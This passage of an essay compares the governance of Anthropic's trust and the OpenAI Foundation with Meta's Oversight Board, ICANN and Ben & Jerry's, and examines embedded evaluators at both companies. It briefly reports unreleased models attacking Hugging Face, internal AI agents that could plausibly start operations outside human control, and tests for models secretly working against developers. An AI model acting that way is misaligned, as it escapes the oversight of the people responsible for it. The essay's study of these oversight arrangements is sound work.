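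Meta's irrevocable funding of the Oversight Board gives better protection in a sudden dispute, because the Board could keep ruling against the company until the money ran out. If Anthropic's stockholders voted to end the trust, the trustees could presumably lose their power during the dispute that provoked the vote. Their control may last for decades, but unlike the Board's funding, it is not guaranteed for any length of time.

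OpenAI's shareholders cannot end the Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors without the Foundation's consent, however large their majority. The greater danger is that the Foundation's own directors will give up that right. OpenAI's board planned to do nearly that in December 2024, but dropped the plan after talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### Is a rich foundation freer than a body that waits for its next grant?

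When Facebook named the Oversight Board's first members, David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, asked how far the Board would go in decisions that undermined the company's business interests, Computer Weekly reported. The OpenAI Foundation faces a harder version of this question because OpenAI's business interests are largely its own.

The OpenAI Foundation depends less on its company's goodwill than Meta's Oversight Board does. Meta can close the Board by refusing to fund it, but OpenAI's managers cannot bankrupt the Foundation by cutting off a grant, because it owns a $190 billion stake in the company.

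However, the Foundation loses money whenever OpenAI's value falls. Suppose its safety committee cancelled an important model and the company lost 10% of its value. The Foundation would be $19 billion poorer on paper, about three quarters of the $25 billion it has pledged to give away. If an Oversight Board ruling did the same damage to Meta, the Board's trust would lose no money immediately, because it holds no Meta shares. Meta might retaliate by withholding or reducing its next payment, but that would be a choice, whereas the Foundation's loss would be automatic.

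The Foundation's directors have less personal reason to seek profit than ordinary investors, because the stake belongs to a charity and they cannot spend it on themselves. A very large stake could make them more careful, since a catastrophe caused by an OpenAI model would probably cost the Foundation much more than a delay. But they can see the loss from a delay the same day, while nobody can observe a catastrophe that the delay prevented. A director who wants to fund medical research also has a good reason to hope that the next model comes out on time.

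On balance, the Foundation is more independent of OpenAI's founders than the Oversight Board is of Meta, but it depends more on its company's commercial success. It could reduce that dependence by selling some of its ordinary shares, since its control does not depend on the size of its stake. Selling 1% of the stake would raise about $1.9 billion. At 4% interest, that would produce $76 million a year, more than twice the $30 million yearly minimum Meta promised the Oversight Board, and would pay for a sizable safety staff whose funding did not depend on OpenAI's share price. OpenAI is not yet listed, so the Foundation would have to find private buyers and might need the company's cooperation.

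A falling share price should not trouble Anthropic's trustees, but they have no known fund for hiring their own experts. Under an agreement described in a 2023 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. A founder could therefore make the trustees' work harder by disputing their requests.

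Anthropic could easily afford to give the trustees money of their own. Lichtenberg reports that it put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $70 billion. Selling a thousandth of them and placing the proceeds irrevocably in the trust would give the trustees about $70 million to spend on experts of their choosing, and they would keep their votes.

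## To whom outside the company do these bodies answer?

The public cannot remove Anthropic's trustees or the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, and neither body has a procedure for hearing complaints from people outside the company. Two state attorneys general supervise the Foundation, but no official has a comparable role over Anthropic's trust. Since autumn 2026, both companies have agreed to let outside researchers work on their premises and publish some of what they find. These researchers can warn people about a dangerous model but cannot stop its release.

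The table covers the bodies themselves, so an outside test of a Claude model, for example, does not count as an evaluation of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

| | Oversight Board | ICANN's board | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published founding documents | Yes | Yes | Yes, since October 2026 | Partly: the safety committee's contract is secret |
| Published reasons for decisions | Yes, for its full rulings | Yes | No | No, though it owes an annual public report |
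| Public meetings or comment | Comments on the cases it takes | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Complaints from affected people | Users can appeal against Meta's decisions | An ombuds office, requests for reconsideration and arbitration | No | No, though anyone can write to the attorneys general |
| Independent review of its decisions | No | Yes, by arbitrators | Only if Anthropic or large stockholders sue | Only if an attorney general sues |
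| Regular outside evaluation | No fixed schedule known | Community reviews, which ICANN suspended in 2026 | No | Meetings with California's attorney general |
| Removal by outsiders | No | Yes, by the stakeholder groups | No, though stockholders can end the trust | No, though an attorney general could go to court |

### What the AI companies left out

When the Oversight Board accepts a Facebook user's appeal, it gives the user a ruling with reasons. Other people can comment while the Board considers the case, and 9,666 did so over Donald Trump's suspension. ICANN holds three public meetings a year at which anyone can question its directors, and people harmed by its decisions can take it to arbitration. Neither Anthropic's trust nor the OpenAI Foundation has similar procedures.

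Some of these features would suit the AI companies badly. An appeal makes sense for a user whose post was removed, but Anthropic's trustees elect directors, a decision that rarely affects one identifiable person. Thousands of public comments would not help OpenAI's safety committee decide whether a model's test results are good enough.

The lack of published reasons is harder to excuse. The Oversight Board explains at length why a single video should stay up. Anthropic's trustees have never said why they let their majority on the company's board lapse for five months, or what they thought of the weaker safety policy. OpenAI's committee has twice asked for a model to be delayed, but the public doesn't know which models or why. A page on each of these decisions would probably tell a competitor very little. Buchanan and Keohane's presumption against institutions that persistently withhold such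 information therefore applies to both the trustees and the committee.

ICANN's example also shows the limits of good procedure, since its stakeholder groups let the board suspend the reviews of its own accountability.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders used to test most models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

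Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about risk could help criminals or competitors if published, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and report their conclusions. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Сизов, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

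OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work.

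Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the OpenAI agreements in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, and staff whom Anthropic encourages to talk | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and pre-approved staff | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
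| What it can publish | Its own risk assessments, without a company veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| What the company can have redacted | Specified categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What it can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

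#### The first published assessment

METR had publicly criticized Anthropic before these agreements. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). It agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

The next assessment was much larger. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, and they interviewed employees about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably caused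 most of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its redaction rights in this case covered any non-public information, which is far broader than the categories it had announced three weeks before. The work had started in August, so an older agreement may have applied.

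Still, the redactions did not hide METR's disagreements with the company. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the report, it was less certain and allowed that the factor might be above two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that figure, but most readers would have liked to know how close it was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

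Evaluators' terms have generally improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review. Anthropic did not use that right or redact anything, but reviewers who know that a company can suppress their work may choose their words more carefully.

#### The limits at OpenAI

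OpenAI's pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. An employee with something embarrassing to report might therefore go to a journalist instead.

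OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. This is reasonable for a first attempt, but the companies could have chosen different terms, as Anthropic did.

The rule against publishing results on internal-only models is a bigger problem. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, and if Transluce found similar behavior in another such model, it could not tell the public. But it could tell the Foundation, because its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about its access. Reporting to the committee is probably the most useful part of the agreement, since it gives the people who can stop a release some evidence that OpenAI's managers have not selected or edited.

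#### Who can end the access?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

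Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's later disagreements with the company make the charge that METR is too friendly look weaker. The objection that METR lacks authority remains strong. The law backs a bank examiner's request for documents, and the regulator can order the bank to change its behavior, whereas METR can only publish a complaint. OpenAI doesn't even have to expel anybody, because it can simply not renew the pilots when they end. Transluce intends to return in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

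Better access would not solve every problem. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A company can also accept evaluators without having a guardian body. Google and Meta took part, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which found that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small operations outside human control, though these would not have been very robust. Nobody has comparable access to the deliberations of Anthropic's trustees or the Foundation's directors, so even if outsiders soon know quite a lot about how Claude behaves, they may know almost nothing about whether the trustees read the report.

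### Auditors and investors

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

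The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. A financial auditor checks accounts against rules that the client did not write, but an AI auditor without such rules may end up checking whether a company followed its own policies. It is also unclear how much the public will learn from the audits. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of its compliance with the accord, although they have agreed to study particular questions rather than audit the company.

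The accord covers Meta, Google and SpaceX, which have no guardian body overseeing their AI work. But the White House made it with the companies, so the people affected by their models have no more say over its terms than over Anthropic's trust agreement.

Securities law has required Anthropic, since its listing in November, to publish audited accounts and describe the risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. If a director joins or leaves, or the company amends its charter, it must announce the change within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, Anthropic must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director sent about it.

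These rules would have been useful in May 2026, when Jay Kreps resigned and the trust lost its majority on the board. They probably would not cover a trustee's departure, because trustees are not directors of Anthropic. Investors might not learn about a departure like Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's unless Anthropic considered it important to them.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Few outsiders could become stockholders before the listing, but now anyone can by buying a single share. This makes the report inexpensive to obtain, but only people who own part of the company have a right to it.

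Investors can sue if Anthropic misleads them about the trust's powers, so its public descriptions of the trust now carry more legal risk than a blog post did in 2023. The public gets much less protection from dangers that would not affect the share price.

### Asking the public

Both companies have asked ordinary people what their models should do. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt et al., 2024) describes the best-documented attempt, an experiment by Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. In 2023 the researchers asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals.

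The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, turned those with broad support into a constitution, and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. Compared with a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, the new model showed less social bias in nine categories and did about as well on language and mathematics.

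The experiment showed that a company can use public opinions to build a working model without making it noticeably less capable. The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding one principle from the research, about respect for disability rights. The participants had no right to demand more, and no one outside the United States took part.

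In 2025, OpenAI asked a more international group of about 1,000 people to compare possible answers from its models. It checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Where the two differed, it changed some passages and put off or rejected other changes. This exercise had a more direct influence than Anthropic's experiment, though OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which answers to accept.

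OpenAI's nonprofit commission, by contrast, was meant to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work. In April 2025 the company appointed Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors, to convene it, along with four advisers, including the labor leader Dolores Huerta. They reported in July after hearing, by OpenAI's count, from more than 500 nonprofit and community leaders whose organizations represented over seven million Americans.

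OpenAI responded to the commission with a $50 million fund for nonprofit and community groups, and in December 2025 the Foundation announced grants of $40.5 million to 208 of them. The commission influenced the Foundation's grants, but communities did not gain a continuing vote on its board or a way to question the safety committee. OpenAI also credited civic leaders when it agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general could have taken OpenAI to court over that decision, so it is hard to know how much anyone else's advice mattered.

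### Can experts or officials replace the people affected?

Most people could not judge whether a company had tested a model properly, even with all the evidence, but METR's staff can, and officials can act on what experts find. On this view, the public is better off with competent evaluators and an attorney general willing to sue than with a vote it would struggle to use well.

The view is right about technical questions. An evaluator can estimate how much a model would help somebody build a weapon, but that estimate does not settle how much danger people should accept in return for benefits such as faster medical research. METR's employees and Anthropic's trustees have no better claim to decide that than the people who would bear the risk.

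Elected officials have a better claim to represent the people affected because voters can replace them, but only some of those people can vote for them. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI answer to the voters of California and Delaware, which together have about 40 million residents. The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to benefit all of humanity, more than eight billion people, so the two attorneys general represent about 0.5% of its beneficiaries.

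The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons began an inquiry in October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and then questioning representatives of four AI developers in public, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee later asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report.

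On 4 December Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to release the information, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

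Anthropic can fairly argue that publishing the evidence could harm the public too, by speeding up the race between developers. That argument is much weaker against showing the evidence to a committee in confidence, although politicians sometimes leak. Six METR employees can currently know more about the danger than the elected committee whose job includes examining it.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) makes a related argument, drawing on Cotra's work on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack. The science of losing control over AI is so immature that evaluators often have to rely on judgment. If they publish as much of their evidence as they can, other scientists can reach their own conclusions, and companies will find it harder to hire evaluators who are too friendly. This would make expert supervision more trustworthy, but people who disagreed with a decision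 still could not change it.

#### Would a global vote work?

From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on some policy changes, and the result was binding if 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 the company proposed abolishing the votes, among other changes. About 669,000 people voted on this in December, and 88% of them opposed the proposal. Facebook had around a billion users, so a binding result required roughly 300 million votes. The company treated the result as advisory and ended the system.

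A vote on AI would have the same trouble with turnout, and organized groups could exploit it. If 669,000 people decide for a billion, a government, a rival company or a political movement needs only a few hundred thousand supporters to win. National campaigns drove many of the registrations for ICANN's election in 2000. An AI company would also have to stop people from using its own technology to create fake voters. Voters would often lack the secret information needed to make a decision about a model.

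These are convincing reasons not to put model releases to a worldwide vote, but they don't justify giving the public nothing. The guardians could still answer to the public by publishing their reasons, taking comments on proposed rules and responding to serious complaints.

Choosing people by lot also avoids much of the risk of capture, since a campaign cannot register its supporters for a random sample. Meta did this on a large scale in 2022, when it brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries, chosen to be broadly representative, to discuss bullying in virtual reality. They had briefing materials and could question experts, which partly answers the objection that the public knows too little. But Meta chose the subject and did not have to follow their views, so the forum had the same weakness as the AI companies' surveys.

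A similar panel could have a modest but guaranteed power over a guardian body. For example, Anthropic's trust agreement could require the trustees to appear before such a panel every year, answer its questions in public and reply in writing to its recommendations. Anthropic could still capture the panel if it chose the organizers or the briefing materials, so someone else would have to run it. The panel could ask why the trust went five months without a majority without seeing secret research or understanding how Claude works.

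## Why did AI firms depart from the earlier models?

Shareholders can end Anthropic's trust but not the OpenAI Foundation's control, probably because of how each company began. OpenAI started as a charity, and two states enforced its obligations as one. Anthropic started as a business, and in 2023 only its founders and investors were in a position to object to the trust's design. The need for money, competition from other laboratories and employees' valuable shares better explain why guardians seldom obstruct a company than why the two designs differ.

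### Who could refuse the company something it needed?

ICANN agreed to let its community dismiss its board because it wanted the US government to give up its contract, and the government insisted on stronger accountability first. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2025. It wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation without a profit cap, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop it.

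Campaigners helped by trying to persuade the two officials who could block the restructuring. In April 2025 a group of legal experts, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), urging the officials to oppose it. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Public Citizen argued that OpenAI owed independent charities at least $30 billion for control of the business. It cited as a precedent the conversion of Blue Cross of California in the 1990s, which yielded more than $3.2 billion for charity.

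Anthropic did not need an official's permission when it designed its trust. It was not a charity, so it did not have to satisfy an attorney general, and it was not asking a government to release it from anything. Investors did have leverage, because they could refuse to put in more money, and the design protects them. The trust's lawyers, quoted by Fried and Reiter, called the override clause "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". Meta did not need an official's permission for the Oversight Board either, and it gave away much less power than ICANN or OpenAI.

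Legal origin matters mainly because it gave the states power over OpenAI. A charity's legal form does not protect any particular outsider. ICANN has been a nonprofit since 1998, yet its board abolished the seats that internet users had elected. Charity law also did not stop OpenAI from taking on investors in 2019. It became a serious obstacle only when OpenAI tried to end the nonprofit's control.

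Outside pressure also works better if it lasts. The US government lost its leverage over ICANN when their contract expired, and since then it has had no comparable way to object to ICANN's delayed accountability reviews. California and Delaware still have leverage over OpenAI because its commitments continue after the restructuring.

### Money and rivals

OpenAI took investors in 2019 because, in its words, "We'll need to invest billions of dollars in the years ahead" (quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*). The earlier bodies did not need investors because Meta could fund the Oversight Board itself and ICANN collects fees.

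The law professor Tallarita (2024) argues in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* that investors seldom invest such large sums without getting some control in return. Anthropic's record supports him only in part. Raising money increased the trust's power, because the trust gained the right to elect two of five directors once the company had raised $5 billion, and three after $6 billion. If the company had not raised those amounts, the trust would have gained the same rights on later fixed dates. Amazon and Google invested billions but hold shares that carry no general vote.

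The Anthropic charter that Fried and Reiter examined protected investors by allowing certain board decisions to require the approval of either a director elected by preferred stockholders or 61% of all directors. The trust's four directors made up 57% of the seven-member board, so they could not have approved those decisions alone. A confidential agreement listed the decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how much it limited the trust's majority.

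However, a shortage of capital cannot be the only reason companies avoid guardians. Google had plenty of money and still refused DeepMind's founders the independence they asked for.

Competition has more to do with how companies behave once they have guardians. Anthropic pointed to its rivals when it dropped its promise to pause development. Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies may do the public little good, because companies without guardians will rush to take up whatever the guarded companies abandon. ICANN does not have this problem. Nobody else runs the internet's central list, so an applicant it turns down cannot go to a laxer competitor.

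But Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all faced much the same rivals and chose four different structures. Competition alone cannot account for that.

### Was it the amount of power?

A founder can more easily give up power permanently when the power is small. Meta could put the Oversight Board's money in an irrevocable trust because the Board only rules on posts. Anthropic's trust has more power, since it elects most of the directors, and Anthropic attached an override clause to it. ICANN's community and the OpenAI Foundation also have great power but no such clause, though in both cases officials were pressing for strong safeguards.

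This is a sensible account, although it depends on a company knowing in advance which powers are small. Unilever thought it did.

### Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2026

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it accepted a board with eleven seats, of which it filled two. The other nine directors were independent and could be removed only at the request of a majority of the nine.

Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finances and operations. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and for the "essential integrity" of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. The agreed priorities included sustainability, charitable giving and opposition to growth hormones in dairy cattle.

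For two decades the two sides mostly kept their disputes private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

Anuradha Mittal became chair in 2018. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements beyond the country's 1967 borders. The Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, could not easily comply, because Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers based on location. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence promising that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board told NBC that this was not its position.

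Unilever very quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it also published disappointing results around that time. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had advised Unilever to end the boycott, joined its board in July 2022. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement that September. Fried and Reiter count his departure among the consequences, but Reuters, in the headline they cite, linked it to Peltz's arrival and a failed deal with the drug company GSK.

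Zinger, then a licensee, had sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's under its Hebrew and Arabic names indefinitely. The independent directors then sued Unilever. That December they won promises of $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and of purchases from Palestinian almond growers. In 2024 they sued again, saying Unilever had broken those promises.

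By the end of 2025 Unilever had spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

### Why guardians might do too much

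According to Fried and Reiter, the founders want guardians because they think that a company should benefit society, that directors chosen by investors will not make it do so, and that people who answer to nobody can be trusted with the job. But unlike profit, benefit to humanity has no agreed measure, so nobody can write a bonus plan that rewards guardians for achieving it.

Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little because they will give way to investors, founders and employees, who have stronger incentives. Fried and Reiter agree that this is a danger and add a second one. A guardian with no money at stake and no fear of dismissal may take a stand that hurts investors and also defeats the mission, an outcome they call "double trouble".

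They say this has happened twice, at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI, where some of the researchers most concerned with safety eventually left after Sam Altman's return.

An override clause is supposed to prevent this mostly by deterrence. Trustees who know that a large majority of shareholders can remove them will avoid angering nearly all of them, though they can still push the company on smaller matters. Fried and Reiter doubt that shareholders would use the clause if humanity were in danger, because few would want to and those who did might fear public anger or government intervention. The clause should therefore restrain unreasonable trustees more than reasonable ones.

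They admit that it also weakens guardians who are trying to protect the public. They do not claim to know whether OpenAI's guardians, whom investors cannot remove, are good or bad for society.

But shareholders would have to recognize the danger. Suppose Anthropic's trustees wanted to stop a model because of ambiguous test results, and its managers disagreed. Shareholders could all see the share price, but most would have no access to the tests. The clause is safest when the danger is obvious, but then the managers would probably stop without the trustees' help.

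### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Self-appointed people have long controlled some large companies without any such disaster. A charitable trust holds roughly 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and its trustees choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company.

Fried and Reiter say that neither example should reassure OpenAI's investors, because both controlling bodies want their companies to make money. Hershey's profits support a school, so trustees who let the company sacrifice profits for another cause would fail the school. The Danish foundation pays for medical research and humanitarian work from its company's earnings. It also exists to give the business a stable basis, which it does by keeping control. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose, by contrast, may require it to give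 up a profitable product.

The legal distinction is sound, but the OpenAI Foundation has come to resemble the other two. It has pledged $25 billion in grants, and its stake in the company makes grants on that scale possible. Fried and Reiter concede that this gives its directors some reason to want profit. Anthropic's trust is much further from the Hershey model because its share pays no dividend.

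Mission bodies also control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but these companies have no outside investors, so Fried and Reiter set them aside too. That leaves Ben & Jerry's and the two AI developers.

### The opposite worry: drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will slide toward maximizing profit whatever their documents require. It takes the term "amoral drift" from Hart and Zingales's theory about takeover threats to listed companies.

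If a company accepts lower profits in order to pollute less, a bidder who plans to pollute can offer its shareholders a high price. A shareholder with one vote in a million knows that refusing to sell will not stop the bid, so they sell even if they would rather have cleaner air. Directors expect this and drop the costly commitment before a bidder appears.

The chapter argues that AI developers defended themselves against shareholders but overlooked a bigger threat from what it calls "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a large financial stake and also provide something the company cannot do without. Superstakeholders can bring the company to a halt, while ordinary shareholders can only vote, sue or sell.

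OpenAI had both kinds in November 2023. Outside investors were considering marking its shares down to zero, but three months later employees could sell theirs at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft was an investor and supplied the computers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed without Microsoft's servers.

Staff posed less of a threat to the earlier bodies. Meta's employees also own shares, but a ruling on one post will hardly affect their savings. ICANN has no shares, and its engineers cannot take the central list to a competitor.

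The chapter discusses paying staff partly in shares that they receive only if the company meets safety goals, and issuing bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps its social commitments. Both look difficult because whoever measured safety would have great influence over staff pay, some harms might appear years after the shares had been handed out, and few investors want such bonds. According to the chapter, an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be the most trustworthy judge of the safety goals, and this role would give the trustees a duty besides electing directors.

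#### Who guards the mission?

Tallarita asks who would make sure that the guardians pursued the mission, even if they did withstand investors and staff. A contract can forbid a company to sell certain assets, but it cannot specify whom to hire as chief executive or when to dismiss them. He considers attorneys general too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. He proposes that AI developers disclose as much information as listed companies do, and that outsiders be given both the power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission.

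Tallarita's doubts about attorneys general were easier to agree with in 2024, before two of them made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control. But reviewing one large transaction under heavy press coverage is easier than supervising a company for years afterward. Tallarita expects that governments will eventually have to take over supervising these companies, according to Board Agenda.

Two other law scholars, Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), object to combining a nonprofit with a business in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*. They say that a business under a nonprofit suffers from "dual incoherence", with the weaknesses of both forms but without their strengths. The nonprofit lacks the independent board that would discipline an ordinary charity. The business avoids the takeover threats and clear duties to investors that would discipline an ordinary company, and it benefits from the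 nonprofit's good name.

Nonprofits struggle to raise capital, which is why OpenAI combined a nonprofit with a for-profit company. Some people who recognize this problem still prefer public infrastructure such as Apertus, an open language model built by two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing center.

Writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in January 2026, the two scholars expected Elon Musk's lawsuit to test whether such mixtures can keep their promises. They cited a 2017 diary entry in which Greg Brockman worried that it would be "a lie" to profess commitment to the nonprofit if OpenAI soon became a business. The trial did not settle the question, because in May the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

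### Can three companies settle the argument?

Both sides rely on the same five days at OpenAI. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors who dismissed Altman had too much power, while Levine-Schnur and Ofir argue that the reversal showed this power was illusory. The dismissal is evidence against the view that guardians always give in. But the directors were not unaccountable, since they lost within a week and in practice answered to the employees.

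The claim that Altman's dismissal made OpenAI less safe rests largely on who left afterward, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. Both had signed the letter demanding his return, and people leave companies for many reasons. Fried and Reiter are suitably cautious, saying only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe.

Ben & Jerry's can also be read differently. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the Israel decision fell outside the board's mandate, because the governing documents tied the mission to the company's history and called it "nonpartisan". If so, a more precise mission and a quick way to enforce it in court might have prevented the trouble without letting investors dismiss anyone. The paper also discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses. This is relevant to his account of who was to blame, though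 it does not refute the argument.

There is also no evidence that Anthropic was thinking of the ice cream boycott. Fried and Reiter say that the risk "can explain" the override clause, which is possible because the trust was created two years after the boycott. But Anthropic's own explanation, that the arrangement was experimental, is enough to account for the clause.

A bigger problem is that the paper came out in May 2026, before Anthropic created the Class F share. The co-founders then held slightly less than 2% of the company each, and Fried and Reiter expected a stock market listing to dilute those stakes and make it harder for the co-founders to obstruct the override. Instead, the listing gave the founders more power. If the Class F share counts in a vote to end the trust, trustees worried about their positions have to avoid upsetting seven people whose judgment the trust is supposed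 to check.

Since 2023, the record at Anthropic and OpenAI has looked more like drift than recklessness. Anthropic's trust went five months without its board majority, and there is no public sign that it resisted the weaker safety policy. Nobody has reported a guardian at either company doing anything reckless. OpenAI's safety committee did request two delays, which is modest evidence against drift.

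Still, money may not be the cause, because part-time trustees without staff can be slow even without financial temptation. Fried and Reiter can also reply that Ben & Jerry's was quiet for twenty years.

### What would happen if OpenAI listed its shares?

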